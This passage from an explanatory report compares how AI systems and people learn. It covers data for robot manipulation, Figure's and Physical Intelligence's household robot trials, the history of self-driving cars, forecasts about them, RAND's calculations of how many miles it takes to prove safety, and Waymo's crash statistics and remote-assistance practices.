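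In 2021 Emin Orhan estimated that networks trained on head-camera and similar video would need at least a million years of it to recognise ImageNet objects as well as people do. Two years later he increased the networks' size and the sharpness of the images along with the amount of video, and his estimate fell to about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, for a network with 2.5 billion weights that also received some labelled pictures at the end. Both figures are extrapolations, so the second could be badly wrong too, but the change shows that an apparent gap in learning efficiency can depend on a researcher's choice of network.

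These studies make the "unfair comparison" explanation convincing for recognising objects, but they support it much less for language. Networks trained on as many words as a child hears still learn differently from children, whose word learning speeds up as they grow. Allowing for priors also doesn't explain why even a pretrained model may need so many expert examples to master a new profession.

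### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change would make a network learn as quickly as an animal.

| Explanation | Change that should close the gap | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited priors | Starting weights grown from a compact genome | People keep their full advantage on tasks with no familiar regularities |
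| Better learning algorithm | A new learning rule, with the same start and input | Many different rules all learn at about the same speed |
| Better experience | Control over what to look at and try | A network learns equally well from a recording of another learner's choices |
| Unfair comparison | Matching input, earlier experience and size | A large gap remains after all of these match |

The virtual chick chambers would be a good place to test these predictions. Researchers could evolve a compact genome in some chambers and use it to start networks in others, then change the learning rule while keeping everything else fixed. They could test the value of active exploration by letting one network steer a virtual chick and showing a second network the same images without letting it steer, as Held and Hein did with kittens. The goal would be to match the learning curve of real chicks.

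Human learning is harder to test this way because nobody has a full record of a childhood. A child is awake for roughly 8,000 hours in the first two years, over a hundred times the length of the footage Vong's group used. With a nearly complete recording, including sound and eye movements, researchers could train a network on what one child saw and heard, then give the child and the network the same tests. If the network did much worse, the difference would have to come from what the child inherited, how the child's brain learns, or the child's ability to act, rather than from how much the child saw and heard.

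## Robots: from factory arms to learned manipulation

Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Most repeat a few programmed movements, such as welding the same seam on every car body. Making a stranger's bed is much harder to program, because every bed, quilt and room is different. Developers therefore try to train robots for such work, but training data for robots is much scarcer than text on the web.

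### Programmed robots and Moravec's paradox

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI built in California around 1970, made its own plans. Its planning program held a list of actions, each with the conditions it required and the changes it caused. To get a block off a platform, Shakey had to find a wedge, push it against the platform as a ramp, drive up and push the block off. The planning worked well, but the vision program could handle only clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks. According to *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), finding a block and a ramp took about an hour.

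Hans Moravec had worked on another early robot, the Stanford Cart, which used a television camera to cross cluttered rooms. It moved one metre at a time, and its computer calculated for about 15 minutes before each move, so a 20-metre trip took five hours.

Factory arms avoided most of these difficulties because engineers arranged the surroundings to suit the program. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions every time, so a specialized gripper and a fixed routine work better and cost less than a general method.

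Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", which researchers call Moravec's paradox. Reasoning programs had done about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 his university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine that roboticists could have built to move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable. In 2016, a member of DeepMind's team still placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

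Moravec's explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people seem good at it only because they had no competition until recently. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

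The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems researchers choose to work on and can't predict which ones will be hard for AI. Vision supports his objection, since it is as old as movement, yet trained networks were recognising photographs well by 2015. A simpler explanation for why machines learned to see before they learned to move is that the web was full of photographs but had no record of how to move.

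### Why robots have so little data

A robot's network has to learn from recordings that pair the robot's camera images with its motor commands. The roboticist Goldberg (2025) points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that such recordings exist only if somebody makes them.

Touch is the hardest part of manipulation to record. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had already found good ways to store and transmit all three. Nobody has a comparable way to store touch or play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman who took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic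 numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took four times as long.

A real robot also has to practise in real time. If an attempt takes 30 seconds, one arm working nonstop needs 347 days to make a million attempts, and people have to repair it and put the objects back. Systems that learn games by reinforcement learning avoid this because simulated games run much faster than real ones.

### Practice on real arms

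In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between six and 14 robot arms working at once to pick objects out of bins. Over two months, the arms made about 800,000 attempts. A network took in a camera image and a possible movement, and estimated the probability that the movement would lead to a successful grasp. The robot made the most promising movement, took another picture and chose again. At the end it automatically detected whether it was holding something, so nobody had to label the results.

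The trained arms failed on 20% of grasps. A hand-designed method failed on 35%, and a network that chose a grasp from a single picture, without correcting it during the movement, failed on 43%. In 2018 another Google team used reinforcement learning on 580,000 attempts and reached 96% success on objects the arms had not practised with.

Grasping suits this approach unusually well because success is easy to detect and most failures do no harm. A robot can't as easily judge whether it has made a bed properly, and plates it drops may break and need replacing.

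### Simulation with randomised physics

A simulator never gets friction and weight exactly right, so a network trained in one simulated world often fails on a real robot. In 2019 OpenAI dealt with this by training a network to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand in many simulated worlds. The training program varied the cube's size and weight, the friction of the fingers, the strength of gravity and the lighting. Whenever the network did well across one range of values, the program widened the range. The network therefore had to find movements that worked under widely varying physics, and OpenAI hoped these would also work on a real hand.

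The network also had a memory, and it seemed to infer from its first few movements how the current cube behaved. This resembles the way a language model adapts to examples in its input.

Training took the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. On the real hand, the network solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest scrambles, which need 26. It relied on a conventional program to choose which face to turn and on sensors inside the cube to track the positions of the faces.

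Goldberg says that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on slight deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic details of a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. For this reason, developers of humanoid robots now separate movement from handling. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the California company Figure, describes a controller for balance and movement that was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomised worlds at once. A different network uses images and touch to direct the robot's arms and fingers.

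### Demonstrations by remote control

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. A network then learns to predict the person's next command from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

Google trained RT-1, introduced in 2022, on 130,000 demonstrations that people recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, such as moving a can next to an apple. RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions from its training and 76% of new ones. Its successor, RT-2, started from a network already trained on images and text from the web. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, so knowledge from the web partly made up for missing robot data.

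A robot foundation model is a single network trained on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, before developers adapt it to particular jobs. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first one, π0, on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven types of robot. The company's *π0.5* (2025) describes getting a robot to do even a simple task in a new place as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. To train the π0.5 model, the company recorded mobile robots in about 100 homes and added data from other robots and the web. The model did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself. A 2026 successor folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry demonstrations.

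If the people recording demonstrations rarely make mistakes, the training data contains few examples of how to recover, and a small mistake by the robot can lead to a situation unlike anything in that data. Physical Intelligence responded in 2025 by having people correct the robot during its attempts and then adding reinforcement learning. One of its robots then made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

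### Recordings of people

Recording people directly is cheaper because it needs no robot. Sunday, another California start-up, gave people gloves that record their hand movements. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the company had collected about 10 million episodes of housework from more than 500 homes.

Figure is building a dataset called Index from videos that people film of themselves doing ordinary tasks. The company reasons that a humanoid sees and moves roughly as a person does, so a network that has learned how people act should need fewer robot demonstrations. By late August 2026, people in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos through its app, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. Every 1,000 hours of video include 373 different tasks and 1,146 objects. Figure has paid the contributors $15 million.

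In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robots had learned elsewhere to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A network with the same design, trained on the same robot demonstrations but not on the videos also used to train Helix 2.5, succeeded in 9%.

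腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict rules. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, partial success earned no credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The article also reports that the comparison network started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network trained on images and text, so the 9% is a low standard to beat. A more demanding comparison, with Helix 02, also favours the videos. With half as much robot data for each task, Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in a single place where Figure had collected data beforehand.

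### Converting datasets into years of a person's life

IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data in a year. The following steps compare that with a person's experience:

1. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 16 × 365 = 5,840 waking hours a year.
2. 100,000 / 5,840 = 17.1, so the recordings last as long as the waking life of a 17-year-old.

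Index grows much faster. In August 2026 people uploaded 30 minutes of video to it every second, or 43,200 hours a day. That is 4.9 years of human activity a day, the figure ifanr reports, or 7.4 years if a day has 16 waking hours.

| Experience | Hours | Years of waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Google's grasping arms (2016) | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| Demonstrations for π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| Index, one day's uploads (August 2026) | 43,200 | 7.4 |
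| Scale AI, one year's collection | 100,000 | 17 |
| OpenAI's simulated cube hand (2019) | 114 million | 19,500 |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the total amount of robot demonstrations at millions of hours, and each million hours is 171 years of waking life. Yet robots still can't reliably do complex, open-ended tasks, while a 17-year-old can make almost any bed. Patel adds that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The person uses the same arm and cameras as a network does, so the difference must lie largely in the learner.

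Counting hours is still a crude way to compare robots with people. People handle things for only part of the day, which makes their learning look even more efficient. But they also feel what they touch and choose what to try, while a robot dataset usually has little or no record of touch and may contain the same task hundreds of times.

### Will more data be enough?

Goldberg compares robots with language models rather than people. He estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that a large model trains on. The largest set of teleoperated demonstrations he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data. At that rate, collecting as much data to train a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

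Collection has since become much faster. By September 2026 Index was receiving 35 minutes of video a second, or 2,100 years of video a year. At that rate Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video, or less than six months with the hundredfold increase it plans. But these videos show people and don't record the forces or motor commands that a robot needs. YouTube already had about 35,000 years of video, and Goldberg says nobody can yet extract sufficiently precise finger movements from ordinary footage.

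He accepts Sutton's view that learning from data will win in the end, but he thinks companies should first combine it with conventional engineering to build useful robots. Those robots can then collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has used this approach to sort more than 100 million packages and gather 22 years of robot data in four years. People step in when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

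Brooks thinks that companies relying on video are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't produce dexterity. One could reply that language models learned to write well about things they had never seen or touched, and Brooks admits their success astonished him. A reader of his essay also mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

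Figure reports a scaling law that supports the case for more data. It trained models on four amounts of Index video, the largest eight times the smallest, and the models' error in predicting a robot's movements fell smoothly as the amount of video grew. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest to within 0.54% of the total range. This is good evidence that the videos teach a network something about controlling a robot, but an eightfold range is narrow, and prediction error doesn't measure how often the robot will succeed at a task such as making a bed.

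The Helix 2.5 results don't settle the dispute with Brooks either. His colleague Benjie Holson points out that folding a towel needs little force and only a few centimetres of precision, and that a camera can show whether the grip is good. Holson proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed a few of these tasks, including washing a greasy pan, after practising each one. Brooks's objection would be much weaker if a robot trained mainly on video could find the right object inside a bag by feel, or work with small parts as fast as a factory worker.

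### Learning from one demonstration

The roboticist Kamil Dreczkowski told a Polish weekly that robots usually need hundreds of demonstrations to learn one task, such as putting a cup on a saucer, and about 8,000 to learn to fold a T-shirt (Rotkiewicz, 2026, *AI napisze poemat, ale koszulki jeszcze nie złoży i nie otworzy piekarnika*). Primates, he said, can learn to handle an object from a few demonstrations. A network trained on only a few examples memorises them and fails when the cup is somewhere else.

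In 2025 Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a method that can learn a task from a single demonstration. It splits each task into reaching the object and doing something with it:

1. A person demonstrates the task once, and the system stores a picture of the object and the path of the robot's hand.
2. Given a new instruction and a new scene, the system looks up the stored demonstration with the most similar object and wording.
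3. It estimates how the new object is turned compared with the old one, and moves the hand to the matching position.
4. It replays the recorded movement from there.

A robot learned 1,000 everyday tasks from less than 24 hours of a demonstrator's time, or under a minute and a half per task. It needed no new demonstration when a cup was at the other end of the table. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting each task in two was about ten times as efficient as training one network to do all of it.

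Much of this efficiency comes from built-in assumptions about geometry, which are less useful when they don't hold. A crumpled shirt has no fixed shape to line up with one seen earlier, and a replayed movement can't adjust if the object slips.

### Homes and factories in late 2026

The best reported result in unfamiliar homes is much higher than Figure's. In July 2026 the company Sunday reported that its robot, Memo, folded laundry successfully 99% of the time in homes it had never seen, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different robots, tasks and rules. Still, a robot that did ten chores a day would fail at four or five of them each day with a 56% success rate, but at only about one every ten days with a 99% rate.

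The speed of Figure's robot varies with the task. In one of the company's videos, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, retrying from another angle after it missed an object. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Some people now pay for this kind of work. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers house cleaning by humanoids, and Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour for such cleaning. We can't tell from the price alone how much help the robots need. 1X is taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, at $20,000, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks the robot can't yet do alone.

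Factory work is further along but more repetitive. In a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers. According to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with theme parks, shops and other public venues accounting for most of the growth. By comparison, companies install more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year.

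Forecasts for humanoids have a poor record, although several deadlines have not yet passed. Moravec expected robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals in the first decade of this century. The Robot Report wrote in 2025 that Tesla's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers "within a few short years". Brooks wrote that investors had told him humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. The company Sunday made a much more modest promise, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would place its robot Memo with 50 households in late 2026.

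| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1991): general household robots, following programs | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Moravec: household robots that learn from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | Missed outside laboratories |
| Moravec: robots that rehearse tasks in simulation | 2020–2030 | Partly true, mostly during training |
| Musk (2024): Tesla sells humanoids to other companies in volume | 2026 | Shipments now expected in 2027 |
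| Investors whom Brooks met: humanoids do most human jobs | about 2027 | Very unlikely |
| SiliconANGLE (2025): Memo in 50 homes | late 2026 | Home trial under way since the autumn |
| Brooks (2025): no profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | after 2035 | Open; paid cleaning has begun |

Brooks's forecast will be hard to judge, because a company can charge for cleaning and still lose money on it. He also expects safety problems to delay humanoids in homes. Doubling all of a small robot's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy, so a full-size robot hits much harder when it falls. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid when it is walking. He predicts that developers will replace the legs with wheels and keep calling the machines humanoids. Sunday's robot, Memo, already has a wheeled base, and the company advertises that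 Memo stays upright when its power is cut.

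## Self-driving cars: late forecasts, working taxis and rare events

A car is much easier to control than a robot hand. It has a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and a computer can record how a person uses all three during normal driving. Developers of self-driving cars have therefore had far more training data than developers of household robots. The main difficulty with self-driving cars is that they have to be extremely reliable, and the situations that lead to serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet encounters few of them.

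### From ALVINN to the DARPA races

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van. By 1991 a version with a few hidden neurons could learn to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its output was a steering direction.

As with robot demonstrations, careful driving gave the network few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this with a program that shifted and rotated each image to show what the camera would have seen if the van had drifted, and calculated the steering needed to get back. ALVINN later steered for 90 miles on a highway. But it needed separate training for each type of road, and it could not handle traffic, junctions or pedestrians.

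Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich instead wrote programs that modelled the road as a smooth curve, predicted where its edges would appear in the next camera image, and used the difference between the predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate. In 1995 the group's Mercedes drove itself for about 95% of a roughly 1,700-kilometre trip from Munich to Denmark and back, with a person ready to take over.

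The American military research agency DARPA then organised three races for driverless cars. In 2004 none of the 15 starters finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered less than eight miles. In 2005 five cars finished a similar course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, relied partly on machine learning. Its lasers could measure only the nearby ground, so it learned during the race what safe ground looked like and used its camera to find more of it further ahead. In 2007 six cars completed a 60-mile course on a disused air base, obeying traffic rules among other vehicles. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for a project that began in 2009 and became the company Waymo in 2016.

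### Modular and end-to-end designs

The 2007 cars had a modular design that split driving into separate jobs. Developers have since replaced most of the hand-written parts with trained networks.

| Module | Job | 2007 | Leading systems now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Find vehicles, people, lanes and signals | Mostly programmed | Trained |
| Predict | Estimate where everyone will be in a few seconds | Programmed, often assuming steady speed | Trained |
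| Plan | Choose a path and speed | Programmed search | Increasingly trained, with programmed checks |

Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. The perception module detects both, and the prediction module estimates that the cyclist will probably swing out. The planner then compares possible actions by adding up their penalties. With invented numbers, a collision might carry a penalty of 10,000 points and each second of delay one point. Overtaking now, with a 2% risk of a collision, has an expected penalty of 200 points. Waiting three seconds, with a 0.01% risk, has an expected penalty of four points, so the car waits.

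If the perception module mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, the later modules cannot recover the lost information. An end-to-end design avoids this by training one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, as ALVINN did. The training signal reaches the whole network, so it learns to keep the information it needs for driving. But engineers find it harder to tell why such a network made a mistake.

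In 2016 Nvidia trained an end-to-end network on about 72 hours of driving, and in one test it steered the car 98% of the time. Tesla switched to an end-to-end design for city streets in 2024, replacing more than 300,000 lines of code. Waymo now trains its networks together end to end, but they output objects and lanes in a form that other software can check.

Imitating human drivers is not enough. In 2018 Waymo researchers trained a planner on 30 million examples, about 60 days of nonstop driving, and it still got stuck or hit parked cars. It improved when they added artificial mistakes to the data, much as Pomerleau had done, and penalised collisions.

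### The forecasts

Most of the forecasts made between 2012 and 2019 came from people with cars or shares to sell.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google (2012): ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Partly true: volunteers in Phoenix, with a Waymo employee at the wheel |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan (2013): several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed |
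| Chris Urmson, Google (2015): his 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | about 2019 | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford (2016): taxis without steering wheels, in large numbers | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft (2016): most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2016): a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a coast-to-coast drive in December 2025 |
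| General Motors (2017): large-scale taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Missed |
| Rodney Brooks (2018): no driverless taxis with free choice of stops, even in part of a major US city | before 2032 | Wrong by 2024, unless remote help disqualifies them |
| Waymo (2018): enough cars for a million trips a day | about 2022 | Missed; about 71,000 a day in March 2026 |
| Musk (2019): over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; first paid rides in June 2025 |

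As with earlier AI forecasts, a good demonstration was weak evidence of how much work remained. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles will usually complete a demonstration without making any. American drivers have about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles, so that car would need to be roughly 1,300 times more reliable to match them.

General Motors gave up on driverless taxis after an unusual crash in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, the company's subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in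 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, but only Cruise stopped, and Waymo kept expanding.

### Twenty hours of practice

The teenager in Patel's comparison practices for 20 hours, which is 500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. By the time Waymo began regular tests with an empty driver's seat in late 2017, its cars had driven about 4 million miles on public roads, almost all with a person at the wheel. That is 8,000 times as far, but the ratio varies greatly depending on what one counts.

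| What counts as experience | Teenager | Waymo, late 2017 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice | 20 hours | 160,000 hours | 8,000 |
| Driving practice, at California's required minimum | 50 hours | 160,000 hours | 3,200 |
| All waking hours to age 16, against road driving | 93,000 hours | 160,000 hours | 1.7 |
| The same, against one year of simulated driving | 93,000 hours | 100 million hours | 1,100 |

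The third row, which shows almost no gap, understates the difference because a teenager spends only a small part of those 93,000 hours in traffic, while the car spent all its hours driving. The last row uses the 2.5 billion miles that Waymo simulated in 2016 and probably overstates the gap, because much simulation repeats similar scenes to test new software. Many of the road miles were also for testing. A fair ratio for learning alone must lie between these figures, but nobody has measured it.

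The teenager is also held to a much lower standard than a self-driving car. Per mile, American drivers aged 16 to 19 are nearly three times as likely as older drivers to be in a fatal crash. Supervision hides some of the risk during practice. A study of 90 teenagers in Virginia found eight times as many crashes and near misses in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months with a learner's permit. Twenty or even fifty hours of practice can therefore be enough to get a licence, but the new driver still has a lot to learn.

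People tolerate this because each teenager drives so little. Three times the average death rate is about one death every 31 million miles, so a teenager who drives 10,000 miles a year will almost certainly never be involved in one. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week at the same standard would be involved in a death about every eight weeks, and regulators would probably shut it down. Companies use much of the extra experience they collect to avoid mistakes that a single new driver might never drive enough to make, and to show that they avoid them.

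### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The simplest case assumes that the cars have no fatal crashes at all during the test:

1. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ.
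2. For cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers, F is 1.09 / 100,000,000, or 0.0000000109.
3. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, n must be so large that cars with this F would get through it without a death only 5% of the time: (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), which is about 275 million miles.

Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so a run with none is unlikely to be luck. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. When Kalra and Paddock published, the largest test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. According to Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

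Every death during the test raises the distance required. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for this case, which yields the following figures.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Detecting a small improvement takes far longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. If it were 5% below, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

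The calculation ignores everything known about a car before it goes on the road. In December 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions, so evidence from design and earlier tests should count too. The contributor and colleagues had reworked the problem to include this evidence, but they still found strong claims hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

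### Waymo's safety record

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The data cover five metropolitan areas and end in June. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

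But those miles included two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second car then hit and killed him. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash, but leaving these deaths out would make the comparison unfair because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the fleet would need 578 million miles, which it would reach around the end of 2027 at its current pace.

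Even then the test would be rough, because the national death rate includes rural roads, motorways and motorcycles. Waymo says that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths, but it has more than enough to compare less severe outcomes.

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
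| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Early results were much less certain. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 2.80 for human drivers, but the Waymo rate was based on only about three crashes in 7.1 million miles.

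Critics have mainly questioned the figures for human drivers, which were adjusted on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo employees carried out the analysis, but they used crash reports that the law requires and published the data for others to check.

The choice of city matters more. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, so its rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human rates towards the districts where it drives most, but cannot adjust them for the time of day. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities have little snow.

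Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The second comparison accounts for the age of the car but not for drunk driving. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

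Empty cars could also make Waymo look safer, because they have no occupants to injure. In California, 47.9% of its miles from July to September 2026 had no rider (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The airbag figures suggest this effect is small, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they opened fell by the same 82%.

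### Taxi services in late 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article predicted that they would likely reach a million by early 2026 if the pace held, but the actual figure in March 2026 was 500,000.

Growth then became less steady. In California, Waymo's largest market, weekly rides fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, while the company kept its cars off motorways for more than two months. Weekly rides recovered to a record 357,000 in September. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said new funding would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company operated in 15 American cities by the end of October. It will probably miss its target.

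The service still seems to be losing money. Hong reports that the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion from July to September on revenue of $372 million. Both figures include other businesses in the division.

Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Denver the same day, but Waymo has to prepare for each new city. In Munich, it planned to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo then removes the specialists and carries employees before it admits the public. In early July 2026 it was about to begin driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by 2 September it was opening the service to the public in all three, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major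 US cities* (2026). In Dallas and Houston, Waymo opened its service to everyone about six months after it carried the first invited riders.

These dates show how long expansion takes but not how much new training data it needs, because Waymo also has to get permits, build depots and wait for cars. In San Diego, for example, it needed state approval, which came in mid-August. Expansion within a city can be fast. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week. This suggests that most of what the networks learn carries over to new streets, and that much of the remaining work is mapping and checking.

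Tesla is trying to avoid the preparation. Its cars rely on cameras, without lasers or detailed maps made in advance, and it can collect data from millions of customers' cars. It began taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. That month Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data, which is 20 million times a teenager's 500 miles. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo considers gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Waymo is a rival with an interest in making this argument, but the history of demonstrations supports it. A system that needs help once in 1,000 miles is very useful to an attentive driver but dangerous without one.

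Chinese companies operate on a similar scale to Waymo. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week on its Apollo Go service in October 2025, and its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 robotaxis by January 2026. These companies do not publish safety comparisons as detailed as Waymo's, so it is harder to judge how well their cars drive.

### Remote help and school buses

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving. In California this happened 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Early in 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 of these workers on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, so one person could support more than 40 cars.

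This arrangement works as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for confirmation first. The fleet had not faced so many dark signals at once before. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited for a reply.

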